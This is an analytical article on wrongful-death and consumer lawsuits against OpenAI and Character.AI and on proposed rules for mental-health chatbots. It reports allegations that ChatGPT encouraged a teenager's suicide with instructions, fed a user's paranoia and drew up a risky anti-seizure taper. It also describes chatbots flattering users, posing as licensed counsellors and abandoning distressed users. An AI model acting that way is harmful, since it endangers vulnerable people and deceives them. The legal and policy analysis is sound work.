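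Suicide usually has several causes, such as depression, isolation or a recent loss. The Raines' amended complaint mentions their son Adam's anxiety and loneliness, and the recent deaths of his grandmother and his dog. Someone may survive years of suicidal thoughts and then die after something makes them worse. The earlier thoughts and the later event are then both but-for causes, meaning that the person would not have died without either. OpenAI therefore can't win on causation just by showing that Adam was already suicidal. The jury would have to doubt that a safer ChatGPT would have changed the outcome.

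Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own decision, which relieves others of responsibility. They make exceptions, for example when a psychiatric hospital had a duty to protect a patient. The Raines allege that the danger was foreseeable and that ChatGPT helped their son plan his death, which is a stronger claim than saying it failed to prevent his death.

Even a verdict for the Raines would reveal little about the overall effect of chatbots. Suppose chatbots caused 10 suicides a year and prevented 30. Ten families could have valid claims even though chatbots had saved a net 20 lives. If chatbots instead caused 30 and prevented 10, the evidence in one family's case might be exactly the same. Nobody knows the real numbers. But a trial could reveal how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, which matters to everyone who used it.

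### What the parents have to prove

The Raines sued under both negligence, which concerns how the company behaved, and strict liability, which concerns the condition of the product. A company can lose a strict liability claim even if it was careful.

| Claim | What the parents must prove | What they allege |
|---|---|---|
| Defective design (strict liability) | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or its design's risks outweighed the benefits | It became a minor's confidant, then encouraged his suicide and gave him instructions |
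| Failure to warn (strict liability) | OpenAI did not warn of a danger that was known or knowable at the time | Nobody told families about emotional dependence or the limits of the safeguards |
| Negligence | OpenAI took less care than a reasonable company would have | It cut safety testing short and launched without age verification or parental controls |

For each claim, the parents must also prove that the failing was a substantial factor in the death. The wrongful-death claim rests on the same faults and lets them seek compensation for their own losses. A "survival" claim covers what their son could have sued for, including his suffering before he died.

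California's risk-benefit test favours the parents on the burden of proof. Once they show that ChatGPT's design caused the harm, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The parents also propose a safer design, in which ChatGPT would refuse to discuss suicide, just as, according to their complaint, it flatly refused some requests that would infringe copyright. That shows such refusals were feasible, but not that they would have been safer, since refusing to talk can also do harm. An alert or a handover to a person would be a better alternative to put to a jury.

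The complaint gives two different dates for when OpenAI dropped its earlier refusal rule: May 2024 and February 2025. If the first date is right, Raine never regularly used a version with the rule, and its removal cannot explain why his use rose sharply in early 2025.

The failure-to-warn claims depend on what OpenAI knew, or could have known, before April 2025. Two of the parents' most quotable pieces of evidence came later. Altman said in July 2025 that young people use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach," and OpenAI admitted in August that its safeguards can degrade. The parents also allege that there were internal warnings before GPT-4o's release, which would be much better evidence if the company's documents confirm them.

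The flags on Raine's messages also date from the relevant period. But the complaint's claim that the moderation software detects self-harm with "up to 99.8% accuracy" weakens this point. If 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning, software that never flagged anyone would classify 99.85 percent of users correctly.

Finally, the parents allege that OpenAI broke California's unfair-competition law by practising psychology without a licence and by violating the criminal law against helping or encouraging suicide. That criminal law applies only to someone who acts "deliberately", which seems hard to prove against OpenAI because its software also kept recommending helplines.

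### OpenAI's defences

OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Its other arguments would matter even if a jury decided that it did.

In the filing, quoted by PC Gamer, OpenAI blames Raine's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". "Unforeseeable" matters most because, in California, misuse generally defeats a product claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written instructions for how ChatGPT should respond to suicidal users, so it plainly foresaw that some would confide in the chatbot. OpenAI's argument is stronger if Raine came up with the fictional pretexts himself.

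A jury could also divide the blame. If it put the losses at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to the user, OpenAI would owe at most $7 million. The jury would hold a 16-year-old to the standard expected of someone his age.

Asianet Newsable reports that OpenAI also relies on a clause limiting its liability and a warning that use of ChatGPT is "at your sole risk". This is probably its weakest defence, because California generally lets minors cancel contracts, and manufacturers generally cannot use consumer contracts to escape strict liability for injuries from defective products.

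The filing says Raine had shown "multiple significant risk factors" for years before he used ChatGPT, according to Carrier Management. Legally, defendants are responsible for the harm they cause even if the victim was unusually vulnerable. Someone who carelessly knocks over a man with brittle bones must pay for his broken hip, even if most people would only have been bruised. Raine's history could still persuade a jury that he would have died anyway, so it matters more to causation than to fault.

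OpenAI has also been sued over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have foreseen the harm or known what the gunman planned. That would be harder to argue about Raine, who allegedly told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts.

**Section 230**, a 1996 law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by somebody else. People therefore generally cannot sue Facebook over what another user posts. Captain Compliance reports that chatbot companies claim this protection as platforms for users' content. But OpenAI's model, not another user, composes ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI's case would be stronger if ChatGPT had merely reproduced a web page. The law firm Houston Harbaugh describes the question as whether a developer can be a neutral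 publisher of machine-generated language.

A Daily Journal report on the Character.AI litigation states flatly that Section 230 does not protect AI companies in wrongful-death cases. The law is probably moving in that direction, but *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, May 2026) still treated the question as open.

### Product, service or speech

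*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), in a University of Minnesota law journal, describes the suits as applying familiar doctrines to a novel situation. Much depends on how a court classifies a chatbot. Strict liability applies to products, so if a court considers ChatGPT a service, the Raines could lose their strict-liability claims but keep their negligence claims. If it considers ChatGPT's replies speech protected by the First Amendment, both sets of claims could fail. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings, according to National Law Review.

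The leading ruling comes from Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI over the death of her son. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the suit go ahead. She treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned specific design features. She also allowed Character.AI to invoke its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech. Bloomberg Government reported that she had rejected the free-speech argument, but she had only declined to accept it at that stage and could have returned to it. She ruled before anyone had presented evidence, and her decision does not bind California's courts.

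A higher court is unlikely to review that decision, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. As AI Productivity notes, a settlement sets no precedent. It also does not establish that the company was at fault.

Courts have issued conflicting rulings on social media. In 2023, a California state judge dismissed a design claim against Facebook because the platform was more like a service than a product, while a federal judge in the same state decided to consider each function of social media platforms separately.

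Looking at each of ChatGPT's functions separately would suit the Raine case. OpenAI could change its memory, age checks or alerts without suppressing any idea, so these features are easy to treat as parts of a product. The words of its replies are closer to the text of a book. In 1991 a federal appeals court ruled that two people who were poisoned after relying on a mushroom guide could not sue its publisher for selling a defective product, because product liability did not extend to the ideas in a book. But unlike a book, which has the same text for every reader, ChatGPT was responding to one boy's messages.

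Even if the replies are speech, the Constitution may not protect all of them. In 2014 the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a state could not punish someone for encouraging suicide, but could punish speech that directly assisted it. By that standard, a free-speech defence would be weaker against the Raines' allegations about detailed instructions than against those about sympathetic remarks.

National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers do not know precisely why a model produces certain words. It may therefore be impossible to trace a harmful reply to a particular design choice. But the Raines can point to decisions that people made, such as what to put in the model's instructions and whether a flagged message should trigger an alert. Since January 2026, California has also barred AI developers from arguing in their defense that the AI caused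 the harm autonomously.

### The coordinated cases in California

The Raine suit is now part of the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases (No. 5431). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (3 February 2026) brought together twelve cases from several counties. OpenAI supported this, but the Raines opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases, including the Raines', which was filed first, until the courts appointed a judge to coordinate them.

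The lawyers who requested coordination described eight of the cases, all involving GPT-4o. Five concern deaths, including those of Raine and 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and three were brought by people who say ChatGPT caused them to develop delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* rightly calls the lawyers' account a partisan presentation. It notes that the plaintiffs in four of the suits treat the law against aiding suicide as a safety standard, so that breaking it would itself be evidence of negligence.

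Coordinating the cases saves the parties from repeatedly questioning the same witnesses. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees and 15 experts. Coordination does not require a single trial, and evidence that GPT-4o was defective would not show that the defect caused each death. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment because the early filings often leave out "many factors and circumstances".

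By August the cases had a new judge, Ethan Schulman, who approved four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and a six-member steering committee. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that he threatened to restructure the team if its members could not cooperate. The defendants now include Microsoft. The court does not appear to have set a trial date.

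A federal court may address some of these questions separately. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoia. A coordinated state case concerns her death, and a federal suit concerns his. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April to pause the federal suit. He reasoned that failure to warn depends on the specific risk a company knew about, and that OpenAI might have known different things about suicide and about violence towards others. The same reasoning could distinguish the coordinated cases from one another, since knowing that ChatGPT can feed delusions is different from knowing that it can endanger a depressed teenager.

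### Suits by nine states

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. Florida's *Complaint* alleges negligence, defective design and public nuisance, but its deception claims differ most from the Raines' claims. It quotes OpenAI's assurance that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and argues that it is false. To win on that point, the state must show that such statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but it doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. Each wilful violation can cost up to $10,000.

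Some of Florida's other arguments are weaker. In its design claim, the state weighs ChatGPT's benefits against dangers that include human extinction, which has little to do with whether the current product is safe for its users.

On 14 October 2026 eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that these suits also mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety and, secondarily, of collecting children's data without proper consent. The eight states share lawyers and long passages of their complaints are identical, so the nine state suits are not the result of nine independent investigations, though OpenAI will have to answer them in nine different state courts. On the same day, lawyers for four individuals filed new suits in San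 Francisco, which they expect to join No. 5431.

### The death of a woman with epilepsy

Another California suit, from October 2026, concerns medical advice rather than suicide. According to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a Chinese woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. They say ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence.

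The consumer groups found the same danger when two Character.AI characters produced schedules for stopping an antidepressant. If the allegations are true, causation may be easier to prove than in the Raine case, because reducing anti-seizure medicine too quickly is a well-known cause of seizures. Medical experts could compare the schedule with normal practice and with what happened to her. The parents would still have to show that she followed the schedule and would not have stopped the medicine without it.

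### The article's proposals for liability

Captain Compliance proposes three kinds of liability. The first would treat therapeutic chatbots as products, so that makers pay for defective design, inadequate testing or missing warnings. The families already argue this, and Conway accepted part of it. A statute would still be useful because it would settle whether the chatbots are products or services, but it would not help a family prove causation.

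From 9 December 2026, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product and medically recognised psychological harm as damage. In technically complex cases, a court can presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if the claimant shows that this is likely. The directive covers only products that reach the market after that date, so it would not help a family in Raine's position, but it contradicts the article's statement that the EU has no clear framework for liability.

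The article's second proposal would hold chatbots that present themselves as therapists to a standard like the one for malpractice. That would suit Character.AI's therapist characters, but it might not cover ChatGPT, the article's main example, because OpenAI doesn't sell it as therapy. The Raines try to avoid this problem by arguing that ChatGPT used psychological methods on their son, whatever OpenAI called it. California's courts may be reluctant to agree. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no duty to prevent his death, because they were not professional therapists. In that case, though, nobody had shown that the pastors encouraged him to die.

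Malpractice rules could leave families with less money than ordinary product liability would. California caps what a family can recover from a health-care provider for losses such as a child's companionship. The cap is $650,000 for most deaths in cases filed in 2026, and ordinary product liability has no such cap. A legislature that adopted the professional standard would need to leave out the cap to avoid this.

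Vicarious liability, the article's third proposal, makes one party liable for another's wrongdoing, just as a hospital is liable for a nurse's mistakes. It would add little to a case against OpenAI, which is already answerable for its own product. It would be more useful against a clinic that entrusted its patients to another company's chatbot and then blamed the developer for the resulting harm.

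The most practical idea in this part of the article is compulsory insurance, which it proposes only for chatbots that claim to provide therapy. Character.AI's bankruptcy is a good argument for extending it to companion chatbots, because a family can win its case and still collect very little from a company that has run out of money.

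## What rules the article, clinicians and critics propose

Captain Compliance also proposes rules that, unlike damages, would apply before a chatbot harms somebody. These rules would get stricter the closer a chatbot comes to providing therapy. Doctors' and psychologists' associations want several of the same rules. Opponents of broad regulation fear that such rules would take away the only support some people have.

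### The article's three tiers

Captain Compliance sorts chatbots by what they do for the user:

| Tier | What the chatbot does | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| General wellness | Offers meditation, sleep tips, stress management or journaling prompts | Protect privacy, say that this is not therapy, make no clinical claims, link to professional help |
| Symptom tracking and education | Tracks mood, explains conditions, offers structured self-help such as CBT workbooks | Protect privacy more strongly, test and audit regularly, involve clinicians in the design, provide human oversight, state the chatbot's limits |
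| Therapeutic conversation | Holds open-ended therapeutic conversations, gives personal clinical advice, addresses serious illness or replaces a therapist | Prove safety and efficacy before sale, report harms afterwards, have licensed clinicians oversee it, limit use by minors and suicidal people, carry insurance, have a human ready in real time |

Sorting chatbots by function improves on most current law, which starts from what the company claims about its product. The depressed woman who talks to a chatbot every night would get the same protection whether or not its maker advertised it as treatment.

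The article also proposes crisis duties for every chatbot, which makes its risk tiers less distinct. Each chatbot would need validated ways to detect suicidal or homicidal thoughts and psychotic symptoms, and the company would have to connect the user with a qualified person and follow up. An app that suggests journaling prompts would be classed as low risk but still need much of what a clinic has. It would make more sense to impose these duties on products that let people type freely and exempt those that only play recorded meditations.

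Another mandate is that safeguards "must not degrade over time or longer conversations". Nobody can prove that of a language model, but a regulator could set a maximum failure rate and test for it. If a tester runs n independent conversations and finds no failure, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95 percent confidence. Showing that a chatbot fails in fewer than one crisis conversation in 1,000 would take about 3,000 long conversations without a failure. Simulated users make a test of that size practical, though they don't write quite like real people.

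The article also proposes that chatbots decline to support decisions that contradict professional medical advice. This rule would have stopped the two Character.AI characters from drawing up schedules for quitting an antidepressant. Read literally, it could also stop a chatbot from helping someone who disagrees with their doctor and wants a second opinion.

### Three products that test the tiers

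A chatbot can move from the lowest tier to the highest within one conversation. A woman might ask ChatGPT how to fall asleep and, two hours later, explain that she lies awake wishing she were dead. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, raised this problem in letters to Congress in April 2026. According to Healthcare Dive, the AMA argued that existing frameworks don't suit tools that can shift "from casual conversation to therapeutic guidance within a single interaction".

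If each product is assigned a tier, ChatGPT goes in the top one because it can hold therapeutic conversations. OpenAI would then need licensed clinicians to oversee a service that people mostly use for other things, and would have to limit teenagers' use of it, even for homework. If each conversation is assigned a tier instead, the software has to detect when the woman moves from one tier to the next, and nobody can run a clinical evaluation at that point, at half past ten at night.

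Assessing safety separately from efficacy would solve part of this problem. A company that does not sell its chatbot as treatment has no reason to prove that the product relieves depression. It could still be required to show, before each major release, that the chatbot doesn't make depressed users worse and responds properly when they mention suicide.

Providing a human in real time would be harder. If ChatGPT's detector raised nine million flags a week, as in the earlier example, and each led to a 20-minute conversation with a counsellor, OpenAI would need about 75,000 full-time counsellors. A more accurate detector, or a quick check before each handover, would reduce the number, but few companies could meet even the reduced demand.

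The tiers work better for companion characters that pose as therapists. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes one on Character.AI that claimed to be a licensed counsellor trained in CBT and had taken part in 40.1 million conversations. It clearly belongs in the top tier, despite the small notice about fiction beneath it.

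People also confide in characters that don't claim to be therapists. If Character.AI removed every therapist character, some users would tell the same things to one playing a best friend or a detective. Whether a character replaces a therapist depends on how people use it, so a company could find out only by examining their conversations. A regulator could require the company to audit a sample of these conversations and apply stricter rules to any character that many people use for help with mental illness.

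A therapy app that has done well in trials could fall into either of two tiers, though it should be the easiest case to classify. A scripted CBT programme for depression is structured self-help, which puts it in the middle tier, but it also addresses a serious illness, which puts it in the top one. The choice of tier could determine whether its maker has to pay for a clinical trial and on-call staff. The article also does not specify whether the app would have to do as well as a therapist in a trial or only better than a waiting list.

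Iftikhar and colleagues suggest certifying any AI system that a company markets for mental health, possibly through something like the FDA's 510(k) process. Under that process, a company must show that its new device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The FDA has not authorised a generative therapy chatbot, so the first applicant would have no suitable device for comparison. The proposal would also not cover ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not market it for mental health.

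### Stopping a conversation about suicide

The article's most drastic proposed rule would prohibit a chatbot from "continuing to engage independently on crisis topics". Adam Raine's parents allege months of such conversations, which makes the proposal understandable. But a chatbot that stops talking to a suicidal person can also hurt them, and Iftikhar and colleagues classify this as an ethical violation in its own right.

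The researchers, based at Brown University, followed seven trained peer counsellors for 18 months. The counsellors wrote instructions telling language models to deliver CBT, tried them out on themselves in 110 sessions and met weekly to discuss what went wrong. Three licensed psychologists separately reviewed 27 simulated sessions. From all this the researchers drew up 15 kinds of violation in five groups:

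- ignoring the user's circumstances, such as by labelling quite different thoughts as the same thinking error;
- collaborating poorly, by lecturing users, validating harmful beliefs or blaming users for their own distress;
- expressing empathy that a machine cannot have;
- discriminating by gender, culture or religion;
- mishandling danger, by missing a crisis, going beyond the model's competence or abandoning the user.

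In one simulated session, a user wrote that days like this made them feel lonely and that it was too depressing. The model replied that it could not provide the help they needed and told them to talk to a professional or someone they trusted. One psychologist called this "absolutely unethical", because the user had been describing rejection and the model had rejected them again. The psychologist wanted the model to show compassion while giving a crisis line number and explaining its own limits. Another said it would have been best to hand the user directly to a person with more training.

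The psychologists and the article therefore agree that the chatbot should hand the user over to a person. They may differ about what it should do before the handover, or if the user refuses it. The word "independently" can sensibly be read as allowing a chatbot to stay in the conversation until a person arrives. In the meantime, it could ask whether the user is safe, keep offering ways to reach someone and refuse to discuss methods. If it stopped responding, a user who wouldn't call a helpline would be left without support.

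"Crisis topics" is also too broad, because it would cover a man grieving for a brother who died by suicide. He may want to talk about suicide for hours without being in any danger. A company facing penalties would probably cut him off rather than risk misjudging him.

The Brown study is better evidence that these failures happen than of how common they are. The researchers did not report how often each violation occurred, so Brown University's *New study* (2025) overstates the results when it says that chatbots "systematically violate" ethical standards. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3, and data collection ended in October 2024. In the simulated sessions, the model replied to a client's lines from a real transcript. The client's next line answered the original human counsellor rather than the model, which could make the model look more out of touch than it would in a live conversation.

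Deceptive empathy is more a moral judgment than a finding. Any reply in which a model writes "I understand" counts as a violation, however helpful the rest of it is. That view is reasonable, but a better model could not disprove it. The psychologists also worked under only one country's ethical code. *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, based on Chinese law and professional codes, that turns each principle into scenarios for testing models.

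*Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024), an earlier paper from the same group at Brown, identifies both over-validation and abandonment as dangers for vulnerable users. This suggests a difficulty for regulators, because a rule aimed only at chatbots that agree too much may produce more chatbots that abandon users.

### What the professional bodies want

The most detailed professional statement is the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots*, published in November 2025 with the help of a panel of 15 experts. It draws on existing research rather than a new experiment. Its main recommendation is that people may use chatbots alongside treatment from a qualified professional but not in place of it. The association accepts that some purpose-built tools have reduced symptoms, though it says large, high-quality trials are lacking.

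The association wants independent audits of safety, efficacy, bias and data security before the release of any AI model intended for wellness or mental-health support. After release, it wants people to check a sample of conversations regularly. It also asks governments for standards that apply to each kind of tool "regardless of intent". These requests are not quite consistent, because an audit rule limited to models intended for such support would not cover ChatGPT, which the advisory treats as one of the less tested products.

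Some of the association's design advice has weak support. It recommends limiting a chatbot's memory so that users don't feel they are in a continuous relationship. In the large British trial by Kirk and colleagues, memory made little difference to attachment. Removing it could also leave a chatbot with no record that a user was suicidal the day before.

*Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in the Journal of the American Academy of Psychiatry and the Law, calls for "zero trust" regulation, in which authorities strictly enforce existing laws and companies show that their products are safe before mass release. The proposal is aimed at what it calls social chatbots, meaning general assistants and companions. The editorial is less critical of tools that clinicians supervise, and says it would be "disingenuous" to ignore the people whom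 AI therapy has helped.

The editorial relies on press reports, lawsuits and other people's studies. One of its examples also weakens its distinction between social chatbots and purpose-built tools. It lists diet advice to someone with an eating disorder among the harms of social chatbots, but the advice came from Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association offered specifically to help people with such problems and withdrew in 2023. A clinical purpose evidently doesn't guarantee safety, so purpose-built tools need testing too.

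Letters from the American Medical Association (AMA), which set out a political position rather than research findings, call on Congress to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness without regulatory review. According to HIT Consultant, the AMA also wants crisis detection with immediate referral, reporting of harm, stricter standards for products aimed at minors and a ban on advertising in mental-health chatbots. The AMA's *AI chatbots and mental health* adds that companies should disclose whether any human oversees the chatbot. Users who know they are talking to a machine may still assume that a person oversees it.

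Psychiatrists favour regulation but disagree about the technology. More than 2,000 of them answered the survey in the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026). Eighty-six percent supported evidence-based standards for AI mental-health apps, 78 percent supported age restrictions on chatbots and 77 percent wanted FDA clearance for therapy apps. Forty percent thought AI-assisted treatment riskier than traditional approaches, while 38 percent thought it would make professionals more effective. Most expected AI to be useful for depression and anxiety, but 59 percent said it would not be useful for eating disorders.

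These opinions come from about one in twenty of the association's members, and most of the respondents don't use AI in their practice. The question about FDA clearance concerned therapy apps, so the 77 percent figure is weak evidence of what psychiatrists would do with ChatGPT.

The main statement from paediatric bodies in this debate dates from October 2021, when the American Academy of Pediatrics and associations representing child psychiatrists and children's hospitals declared children's mental health a national emergency. ChatGPT appeared a year later, so the declaration is evidence of need, not a judgment on chatbots.

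### The case against broad restrictions

That need is the strongest argument against strict rules, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, makes it at length in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, from August 2026. The paper says that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. It attributes this number to rural areas, but only about half that many people live there, so the figure must include towns and cities as well. Cost and stigma keep other people from getting care, and a chatbot is available at three in the morning, when a friend or a clinic may not be.

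Some users seem to benefit. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association surveyed 1,242 psychologists, many of whom had patients who talked to chatbots regularly. Of that group, 68 percent had patients who felt supported or validated by a chatbot, and 41 percent had patients who used one to reinforce healthy coping skills. However, 36 percent reported patients becoming dependent, and 15 percent reported distorted thinking or delusions. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* also found that 40 percent of psychologists were optimistic that chatbots could help when no professional is available.

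All these figures, including those for benefits, count psychologists rather than patients. If each psychologist had ten patients who used chatbots, and 15 percent of psychologists had seen one patient with delusions, only 1.5 percent of those patients would be affected. Only 6.3 percent of the invited psychologists completed the survey, and their patients already had a professional to talk to.

Whether access to chatbots helps overall depends on what care users would otherwise have had. Suppose a chatbot lowers a depression score by b points compared with no care, therapy lowers it by t points, and a share d of users would otherwise have had therapy. The average gain is then b − d × t. If the chatbot works half as well as therapy, users are better off on average as long as fewer than half of them gave up therapy for it. Among people who can't afford a therapist, d is close to zero.

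This is a good reason not to ban a chatbot that works, but a weak one when the benefit is unknown, as it is for most general assistants. A few deaths may also not show up in average results. The American Psychological Association adds that people without other care may be the most likely to become dependent. It also warns that governments could use cheap chatbots as an excuse not to pay for human care.

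ITIF objects to particular restrictions as well:

- Age checks make every adult give up some privacy, and teenagers find ways around bans.
- A vague duty to prevent harm would lead companies to block useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality.
- If parents can read the logs, teenagers in hostile homes lose a private place to ask for help.
- Legal time limits replace parents' judgment and are easy to evade with a second account.

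The second and third objections are the most persuasive. The psychologists' association also accepts that a chatbot may be some young people's "only private or psychologically safe outlet". The objection to time limits is weaker against Adam's Law, which lets a parent change the defaults.

ITIF is least convincing on sycophancy, which it calls a scapegoat. It argues that sycophantic models should be left alone because research shows that users prefer them. But the study by Cheng and colleagues also found that such models made people surer they were right and less willing to apologise, so users may prefer models that are bad for them. ITIF also says that only 9 percent of Claude's answers are sycophantic, but Anthropic's figure covered only requests for personal guidance, and the rate was much higher for questions about relationships.

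ITIF has a point that "excessively sycophantic" is hard to define, since a polite reply can look like flattery. Lawmakers could instead name the behaviours they want to prevent, such as encouraging someone to stop a prescribed medicine or to avoid their family.

ITIF supports some regulation, including crisis referrals, and praises Utah's requirement that therapists help develop mental-health chatbots. Utah also expects companies to test that their chatbots pose no greater risk than therapy with a licensed professional. But trials have rarely compared chatbots with therapists or looked carefully for harm. This standard could also exclude a chatbot that is somewhat riskier than a therapist but much better than nothing.

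### How the proposals compare

The article is closer to the psychologists than to ITIF, though all three want chatbots to direct suicidal users to people:

| Issue | Captain Compliance | American Psychological Association | ITIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Clinical evaluation for therapeutic conversation | Independent audits of models intended for wellness or mental health | Standards no higher than for human professionals |
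| Suicidal users | Connect to a person and stop engaging alone | Tested crisis protocols with clear contact details | Crisis referrals, and tighter limits on unproven chatbots |
| Minors | Strict limits on therapeutic conversation | Independent testing before children get access | Parental controls, but no bans or legal time limits |
| Commercial use of chats | No advertising or sale | No sale or unapproved commercial use | Label paid content, but allow targeted advertising |

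They disagree more about how to treat purpose-built products. ITIF would let a chatbot that has met professional standards discuss suicide more freely than a general assistant. The AMA also sees promise in "well-designed, purpose-built" tools, according to Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *AMA urges safeguards for AI mental health tools* (2026). The article's top tier imposes many duties on the makers of these tools but doesn't clearly reward good evidence. Even a chatbot that had helped suicidal teenagers in a trial would face strict limits on treating them. Letting proven products do more would give companies a reason to run trials. General assistants would still need their own basic standard, because suicidal people will talk to them regardless of the law.

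The article goes beyond the clinicians mainly in its ban on engaging alone and its requirement for real-time human backup. It omits some of their simpler proposals, such as a ban on chatbots claiming to hold a professional licence, which both the AMA and the psychologists want. It also doesn't address cultural or religious bias or propose more spending on human therapists, although it attributes people's turn to chatbots to a shortage of therapists.

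The psychologists also recommend that clinicians ask patients whether they use chatbots and what they discuss, which needs no new law. Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist but not from ChatGPT, might have denied using it. But a patient reluctant to say "I want to die" may find it easier to admit to talking to a chatbot at night, and the therapist can then ask why.
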